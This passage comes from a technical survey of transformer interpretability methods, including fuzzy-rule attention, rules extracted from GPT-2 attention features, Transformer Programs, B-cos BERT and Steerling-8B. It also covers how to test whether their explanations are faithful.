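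The features have no units, the centre of "high" can differ for each client and feature, and even the direction of the scale is arbitrary. If someone reverses the signs of all the query entries in a layer, the centres of their membership functions, and the coefficients that multiply them in the rules' outputs, every firing strength and forecast stays exactly the same. But the set that had the largest centre now has the smallest, so each "high query" becomes a "low query". This can't happen with "high temperature", because the thermometer fixes the direction.

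Haznedar and Karacan also tried triangular membership functions, which raised the MSE on ECL only from 0.172 to 0.176. A triangular function is exactly zero outside its base, so some rules would not fire for a given input. That could make the active rules easier to list, but the features would still have no names.

### Rules learned from brain recordings

Jiang and colleagues do show what their rules learned. They tested the Fuzzy Attention Layer on data from two experiments in which pairs of people, sometimes holding hands, looked at emotional pictures. Participants classified the pictures as negative or neutral in one experiment and rated them in the other. Each number in the table is the average percentage accuracy over five training runs with different random seeds.

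| Experiment | Each token is | Fuzzy | Ordinary transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | a channel | 67.7 | 60.6 | 55.3 |
| Classifying | a moment | 79.9 | 76.2 | 65.5 |
| Rating | a channel | 67.0 | 57.4 | 64.0 |
| Rating | a moment | 78.0 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

The fuzzy model's advantage over the transformer is statistically significant in all but the last row. This evidence of accuracy is stronger than FISformer's because it includes repeated runs. But the largest gains came when each token was a channel, and in that version the fuzzy layers can't relate one channel to another. The gains therefore don't show that the rules capture interactions between channels.

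Jiang and colleagues examined the rules learned by their best-performing model. For one trial in which the participants held hands, the strongest of the ten rules had a normalised firing strength of 0.32, and the next four had strengths of 0.17, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.10. It takes six rules to pass 90% of the total, so although ten rules are few enough to read, an accurate account of this trial would have to mention most of them. The rules also overlap in content, as five of them have the same channel, over the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex, among their top three.

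In the version with moments as tokens, several rules' firing strengths differed most between the two conditions about five seconds after a picture appeared, which is roughly how long blood flow takes to respond to brain activity. One rule's prototype also had the typical shape of that response. In the examples Jiang and colleagues show, the model was right when the recording followed this shape and wrong when it did not.

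The agreement with neuroscience makes the rules plausible and suggests that the model learned from a real signal, not just noise. But a difference in firing strength shows only that a rule carries information about hand-holding. As with probing, the classifier may not use that information. Jiang and colleagues did not remove a learned rule and measure how the prediction changed. Some differences would also reach p < 0.05 by chance, because there are ten rules and many channels and moments to compare.

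### Fuzzy units in a language model

Oskin ran erasure tests on fuzzy units. Oskin's feed-forward model is a 12-layer text generator with 125 million parameters, trained on web pages. Each feed-forward layer has 2,304 ordinary units and 384 pairs of membership degrees, A and B. Every pair produces "A and B" and "A but not B". After one pass through the training data, the model's perplexity was 19.11, compared with 19.00 for a standard model of the same size. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the fuzzy model scored 78.8% and the standard model 80.7%.

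Few of the pairs work as two-part rules. In every layer examined after the first, B averages about 0.5. When B is 0.5, "A and B" and "A but not B" both equal half of A, so the "not" makes no difference. Oskin found fewer than ten units in the whole model where both parts clearly mattered. In the clearest pair, A responds to frequent tokens such as commas and "the", and B separates these from content words such as "Nintendo".

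Oskin then removed parts of the model and measured, in nats, how much its loss rose. A rise of 2.23 nats multiplies perplexity by about nine.

| Removed part | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| All fuzzy units in the first layer | 2.23 |
| All fuzzy units in the model | 5.16 |
| The same number of random ordinary units in each layer | 4.63 |
| One readable fuzzy unit | under 0.001 |

The fuzzy units in the first layer matter as a group. But removing all the fuzzy units did only slightly more damage than removing the same number of ordinary ones, and removing a single readable unit did almost no damage. Negating B in that unit, which changes "A and B" to "A but not B", also hardly changed the predictions.

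Oskin attributes this to redundancy, since many units may carry the same feature. To test the feature itself, Oskin removed the direction that separates function words from content words from the first layer's output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction related to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

These are good tests of whether the model uses the two distinctions, but they don't show that it uses them through the rules. A standard network probably has important directions of this kind too, and flipping B, which tests a rule directly, had almost no effect. Oskin concludes that a firing unit is evidence that a feature the model uses is present, but not that the unit caused the prediction.

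What the units learn also depends on the task. In the text model, the average of A × B in the first layer fell from 0.195 early in training to 0.087 after two passes through the data, so the rules became less distinct as the model improved. Oskin also trained small networks on parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When these networks learned to solve it, the share of units with a real two-part rule jumped from 0.6% to 47.5%. A network can learn such rules when they help, but few seem necessary for predicting text.

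A later version adds the fuzzy quantifiers from the previous section. If M_t is a quantifier's membership degree at token t, its fading maximum is:

$$E_t=\max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1})$$

Oskin found four quantifier units that each respond to one word and raise the probability of a grammatically related word. For example, one has a degree of 0.57 at "neither" and favours "or" and "nor". With a typical half-life of 1.52 tokens (γ = 0.63), the unit still has a value of at least 0.36 at "quick" in "neither quick nor", where the model predicts "nor". This is a readable account of how one token affects the computation at another.

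The evidence for it comes from the units' activations and output weights. The erasure tests above used the model without quantifiers, so they don't show whether the predictions depend on these four units. Oskin's rough estimate is that people could name about 2% of the network's parameters. The fuzzy share of a feed-forward layer is also limited, because training failed in every run where fuzzy units took up 75% or more of the layer's budget.

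### Fuzzy values in attention

Oskin tested fuzzy attention values in models of the same size. In the design from the previous section, each value entry, or channel, is a single membership degree. A second design forms "A and B" and "A but not B" from pairs of degrees. Oskin calls a channel selective if it varies from token to token and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for more than half the tokens.

Oskin's summary says that 44% to 62% of channels were selective across five designs, although the full results go down to 38%. The outcome depended on which of the two training penalties Oskin applied. "Clear degrees" in the table are within 0.1 of either end of the scale. In the paired design, they are measured separately on A and B.

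| Design | Penalty | Selective channels | Clear degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single degrees, all heads | Towards 0 | 44% | 74% |
| Single degrees, all heads | Towards 0 or 1 | 46% | 74% |
| Single degrees, all heads | Both | 59% | 81% |
| Pairs, half the heads | Towards 0 | 60% | 32% |
| Pairs, half the heads | Towards 0 or 1 | 44% | 73% |
| Pairs, half the heads | Both | 38% | 84% |

The fourth row shows that a selective channel can have unclear conditions. If A and B are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which counts as clearly off even though neither condition is clear. With both penalties, A and B are clear but almost always off, so "A and B" rarely fires and many channels become constant.

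Oskin could name a meaning for about half of the selective channels, or roughly a fifth to a third of all channels. For example, one responds to words such as "body", "mind" and "love", and another to "businesses" and "taxes". Selective channels were more common in deeper layers, which counts against the common view that attention heads respond mainly to punctuation and position.

None of this makes the attention weights easier to explain, because Oskin leaves them unchanged. The fuzzy values describe what content a head moves between tokens, but not which tokens those are.

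Oskin also combined fuzzy attention values with the fuzzy feed-forward layers. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", one version of this model predicted "worst" with a probability of 0.83. Oskin split the score for "worst" into contributions from heads and units. A unit that favours superlatives and a unit that favours negative words such as "not" and "less" were among the largest contributors.

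A standard transformer had similar units for the same sentence, with one for superlatives and another for unpleasant words. The fuzzy model also shows the operation inside each unit. In the superlative unit, that operation was one group of determiners "but not" another group of determiners. Oskin does not claim to understand why this produces superlatives, so a person can read the rule and still not learn why the model predicted "worst".

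The contributions add up to the score but don't show what would happen if a unit were removed. This is a serious gap, because removing one unit from the earlier model had almost no effect. Oskin leaves editing a unit and measuring the effect to future work. All the language-model results also come from single training runs of models far smaller than current ones.

### How to test a fuzzy rule

The tests researchers use on attention also work on rules. For erasure, set one rule's firing strength to zero and renormalise the others. If rule k has normalised strength f̄_k and output y_k, and the forecast is y, the forecast changes by

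$$y_{-k}-y=\frac{\bar f_k}{1-\bar f_k}\,(y-y_k)$$

In the electricity example from the first section, the forecast was 92.7 megawatts. Removing the "high and high" rule lowers it to 60, and removing the "low and low" rule raises it to 100. The stronger rule has the larger effect here, as a reader would expect.

A rule that fires strongly doesn't always have much effect on the output. Removing a rule with a strength of 0.8 and an output of 93 would change a forecast of 92.7 by only 1.2, because the other rules give nearly the same answer. Ranking rules by firing strength can be as misleading as ranking tokens by attention weight. Where a model contains similar rules, as Jiang and colleagues report for theirs, a researcher should remove them as a group as well as one at a time.

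The formula gives the exact effect of removing rules only when the rules produce the final output. In a deep network, later layers respond to the removal, so researchers have to run the model without those rules and compare the result with removing random ones. Adame and colleagues' one-rule version comes close to testing all the rules together in this way, but it is a separate model.

A counterfactual test can change the firing strengths but not the rules' outputs, for instance by shuffling the strengths among the rules. It can also test the labels by changing the input. If the temperature rises from 25 °C to 30 °C at 60% humidity, the two electricity rules give a forecast of about 109 megawatts. If a network that supposedly uses these rules gives a very different answer, the rules do not describe it faithfully. A researcher cannot raise FISformer's "feature 300" in this way, because it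 has no counterpart in the data, but could still set the internal entry directly and check whether the forecast changes as the rule predicts.

Testing seed stability requires several training runs. The order of the rules is arbitrary, so a researcher has to match each rule in one network to the most similar rule in another and then check whether matched rules fire on the same inputs. Unstable rules could still describe each network correctly, but they would be a problem for Jiang and colleagues, who use their rules to draw conclusions about the brain. Jiang and colleagues already trained five networks for each setting, so they could compare the rules without more training.

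In a related test, Khaled and colleagues trained 30-rule systems on the power plant data, starting with fuzzy sets of six different widths. With Gaussian membership functions, R² was about 0.94 when the sets started wide, but about −3.9 for the two narrowest starting widths. With Cauchy functions, which fall off more slowly, R² stayed near 0.94 for all six. They compared errors and how the widths changed during training, but not whether the same rules emerged.

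The same tests would have to be run on an ordinary transformer for comparison. For FISformer, the comparison could cover single variables but not pairs, because none of its rules refers to two variables.

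## Readable rules drawn from attention or built into the model

A rule such as "if the current token is 'then' and 'If' came earlier, switch this feature on" connects two tokens without fuzzy logic. Researchers can extract such rules from a trained model or design a model whose explanation is part of its computation.

### Rules extracted from GPT-2

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules describing sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to write a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, or features, are active only in recognisable contexts, such as text about cars. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate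 it most, which is subjective and can miss part of what the feature responds to.

Earlier work traced how features in one layer activate features in the next, but took the attention weights as given. Friedman and colleagues wanted to explain why a head attends where it does. A head's score for two tokens is a dot product, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For a feature q at the current token and a feature k at an earlier one, they computed two numbers from the model's parameters:

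$$\text{attention score}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k,\qquad \text{value score}(k)=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u$$

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two features, u is the direction of the output feature to be explained, and the W's are the head's query, key and value matrices. A high attention score means that q draws the head's attention to k. A high value score means that attending to k activates the output feature. The rules take three forms:

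- **Skip-gram rules:** one token followed later by another activates the feature. A first-layer feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- **Absence rules:** another token suppresses the feature. A feature that is active at "com" after "://", near the end of a web address, is suppressed if "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting rules:** the feature depends on how often a token occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

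Absence rules follow from the softmax. Suppose that at "com", a head gives "://" a score of 2 and "com" itself a score of 0, and that only "://" activates the feature. The weight on "://" is then 0.88. If "twitter" is present with a score of 3, that weight falls to 0.26, and a second "twitter" lowers it to 0.15. Someone who looked only at the texts that most activate this feature would see web addresses and could easily overlook that "twitter" was missing from them.

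To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head and predicted that a feature was active at a given token if any rule on its list matched. The input dictionary's 24,576 features form about 604 million possible pairs, which the team narrowed to 10,000 for each output feature before ranking them. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Predictions were generally worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules.

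This test is lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The active examples had the highest activations, and the inactive ones were random. Random text seldom contains "If" followed by "then", so the test rarely catches a rule that matches when the feature is inactive. The researchers also left absence rules out of the predictions, although they found a possible suppressing token for more than a quarter of features in the first layer and for more in higher layers.

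The researchers tested absence rules in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a suppressing token to the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The feature's activation fell further with each copy. This is their best evidence, because the rule predicted how changing the input would affect the feature. However, they don't report the same test with unrelated words, which would also draw some attention away.

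Each rule names one feature per token, but the actual attention score sums contributions from many feature pairs, including pairs that depend on position. The search also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and activates the output, but a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and pass on the information that the token is an adjective. In later layers, the input features also need explaining, and the rules don't cover the feed-forward networks between attention layers.

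Friedman and colleagues also tested the rules against the activity of single features, not against GPT-2's next-word predictions. A rule could therefore correctly describe an attention head that has little effect on those predictions.

### Models that convert into code

Extracted rules can be wrong because the model doesn't compute with them. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this problem by restricting a transformer so that it converts exactly into a Python program.

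A Transformer Program stores information in separate named variables instead of mixing it in one vector. Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table pairs each possible query with one key. The head gives a weight of 1 to the nearest token with that key, or to the first token if none has it. Other heads count matches, and the feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

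In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers, such as "a 1 b 2 a", and the model should continue with "1". The first head in the learned program copies the preceding token to each position. The second head contains the line `if token in {"a"}: return attn_1_output == "a"`. At the last "a", this head therefore attends to the position after an earlier "a" and copies the number there. This is a small induction head, and the code shows both where it attends and why.

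Gradient descent can't train all-or-nothing choices directly, so training begins with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each mixture to one option. Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained programs to sort lists, recognise balanced brackets, find names in text and classify texts. They report reasonable performance compared with standard transformers of similar size, although the discrete choices made training harder.

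In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined how well such programs work and how much people can learn from reading them. They trained models with up to four layers on nine tasks. For five of those tasks, the table shows the percentage of output tokens and of complete answers that the best model for each task got right.

| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
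|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort a list | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Check two kinds of nested brackets | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers | 75.12 | 2.73 |

An automated search for errors found a mistake in the counting program that the test set had missed. Given seven copies of the number 4, the program counted them correctly but answered six. Its code showed that it had no label for seven, because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. They then tested the models on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and every model answered every input correctly.

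The ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1, even though it had counted the 4s correctly. The final classifier multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up many such terms. Including the count of 4s changed the second-place scores from 15.89 to 7.31 for "3" and from 15.80 to 14.35 for "4", so the program chose "4". Lee and colleagues could trace this mistake exactly, but they did not work out the program's overall method for ranking. A larger model with more training data made a similar mistake, again after a correct count.

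A program also describes only the final, discrete model. Partway through training on addition, a model that still used mixtures got 90.5% of complete answers right. The program extracted at that point got only 14.2% right, so it would have described that model poorly.

### Token scores that add up exactly

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a different kind of explanation into BERT and two similar models. The explanation gives each token a score, and the scores add up exactly to the model's output for a class. For any one input, most of a neural network acts like multiplication by a single matrix that depends on the input. Networks also add constants, called biases, that belong to no token, so Wang and colleagues removed them, along with activation functions in the final classifier that don't fit this scheme.

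They also replaced each ordinary dot product with a B-cos transformation, in which ŵ is a weight vector scaled to length 1:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The second factor shrinks the result unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For example, if x is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. With B set to 1.5, the value used in most of the experiments, the result is 3 × √0.6 = 2.32. The aim is to make the model respond mainly to clear, relevant patterns, so that fewer tokens get high scores.

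The table shows comprehensiveness for BERT in percentage points, averaged over masking the top 10% to 90% of tokens. "Best other method" is the highest score among methods other than attention that explain a model after training.

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Best other method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
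| Attention, B-cos BERT | 33.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Best other method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos scores, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Comprehensiveness scores can be compared fairly only between explanations of the same model. Within B-cos BERT, the lead averages 8.7 points, which is substantial. Wang and colleagues emphasise a larger average lead of 14.6 points, but that is over the best method on ordinary BERT.

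Masked texts may be unfamiliar to these classifiers, so Wang and colleagues added a test without masking. They joined texts of different classes and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the text of that class. B-cos scored 88% on news, 70% on film reviews and 78% on hate speech. Attention scored exactly 50% every time, because its weights are the same for every class. On film reviews, a sampling method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher than B-cos, at 71%.

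Five annotators also rated explanations for 50 predictions on a scale from 1 to 5, a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They found B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three other methods and agreed with them more. Both differences were statistically significant.

B-cos BERT was about 1 percentage point less accurate than ordinary BERT on news and hate speech, and 4.2 points less accurate on film reviews. It also overestimated hate speech more in texts containing the word "black". The correct figure was 49.0%, but ordinary BERT labelled 52.9% of these texts as hate speech and B-cos BERT labelled 56.9%. With B raised to 2.5, the figure rose to 73.5%. A model redesigned to be easier to explain can therefore rely more on a misleading pattern.

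Scores that add up exactly don't necessarily predict the effect of removing a token, because the matrix for each input includes the attention weights, which change when a token is removed. In the "not very good" example, subtracting the contribution of "not" from the first entry of the output gives 0.36, but blocking attention to "not" gives 1.08.

### Training a model on the interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the prediction of such changes part of their definition of faithfulness. An explanation has to meet two conditions:

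- **Agreement:** its scores predict the effect of an intervention. If the scores imply a change of Δ̂ in the output and the actual change is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included interventions of that kind, so its response is not just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

An explanation is then faithful only for a particular set of interventions, such as masking tokens. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to meet these conditions and trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. During training, they replaced a random share of the tokens with a mask marker and the model learned to fill them in, so inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data.

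To get agreement, they placed a concept module just before the output layer. It rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum:

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each k_i measures how active a named concept is, from 0 to 1, and K_i is that concept's learned direction. The u's and U's play the same roles for unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to the score of every possible word. If a concept's direction adds 2 to the score of "oven" at full strength, then at an activation of 0.9 the concept adds 1.8. Switching it off in the module, with everything else fixed, lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

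An automated system had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts before training, whereas people had to name Oskin's fuzzy features afterwards. In a check of 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well candidate names fitted each concept's characteristic words. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings support the labels, but whether the model's activations match them needs a separate test. A language model compared concepts' names with the words their directions favour most and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

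After the main training stages, the concept module accounted for 87.6% of the output score by Madsen and colleagues' measure. But that figure includes unnamed concepts, and the module has three times as many of these as named ones. Each token's prediction uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a reader may recognise only a minority of the terms.

The sum also covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain how attention combined the tokens that activated a concept. To score input tokens, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask marker as the blank input. In training, each position held either a real token or the marker, never a blend of the two. This contradicts their argument that the model was trained on every state along the path from the marker to the real token. None of their four interpretability metrics tests whether the token scores predict the effect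 of masking.

Madsen and colleagues' steering experiments illustrate why validity matters. Steering adds a concept's direction to the internal vectors in earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After the first 1.2 trillion tokens of training, about a third of the concepts they tested never became active at any steering strength. They attribute this to the absence of steering during training. They then added short training phases in which they steered the model and rewarded the right response. In a comparison of two otherwise identical runs, these phases mainly improved text quality, raising its rating from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2. The rating for expressing the concept rose from 1.21 to 1.24.

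Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, rather than a penalty that grows.

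### How far each approach can be trusted

Making attention look more orderly does not achieve the same thing. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) trained GPT-2 with a penalty on attention between separate phrases and called the resulting patterns interpretable. The experiments measured perplexity and attention patterns but included no interventions to test what the patterns mean. In one example, the final token gave 58.4% of its attention to the opening phrase "The neural network" and 18.2% to the closing "safety alert", and Diederich concluded that the model based its decision mainly on these two phrases. But the opening phrase contains the first token, which is often an attention sink, meaning it receives high attention regardless of its content.

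Rules extracted after training describe a model that people already use, but every rule needs testing. There can also be too many to read. At 100 rules per feature, the full dictionaries for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need about 29 million rules.

The code of a Transformer Program always matches the discrete model, but people may still struggle to understand it. The ranking program was too hard to follow as a whole, even though its model was far smaller than those in common use.

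Training on interventions worked at the largest scale, but the guarantee covers only the interventions used in training. Madsen and colleagues masked tokens and steered concepts, but did not train Steerling-8B with altered attention weights. The model's response to a counterfactual attention test would therefore be as hard to interpret as an ordinary transformer's.
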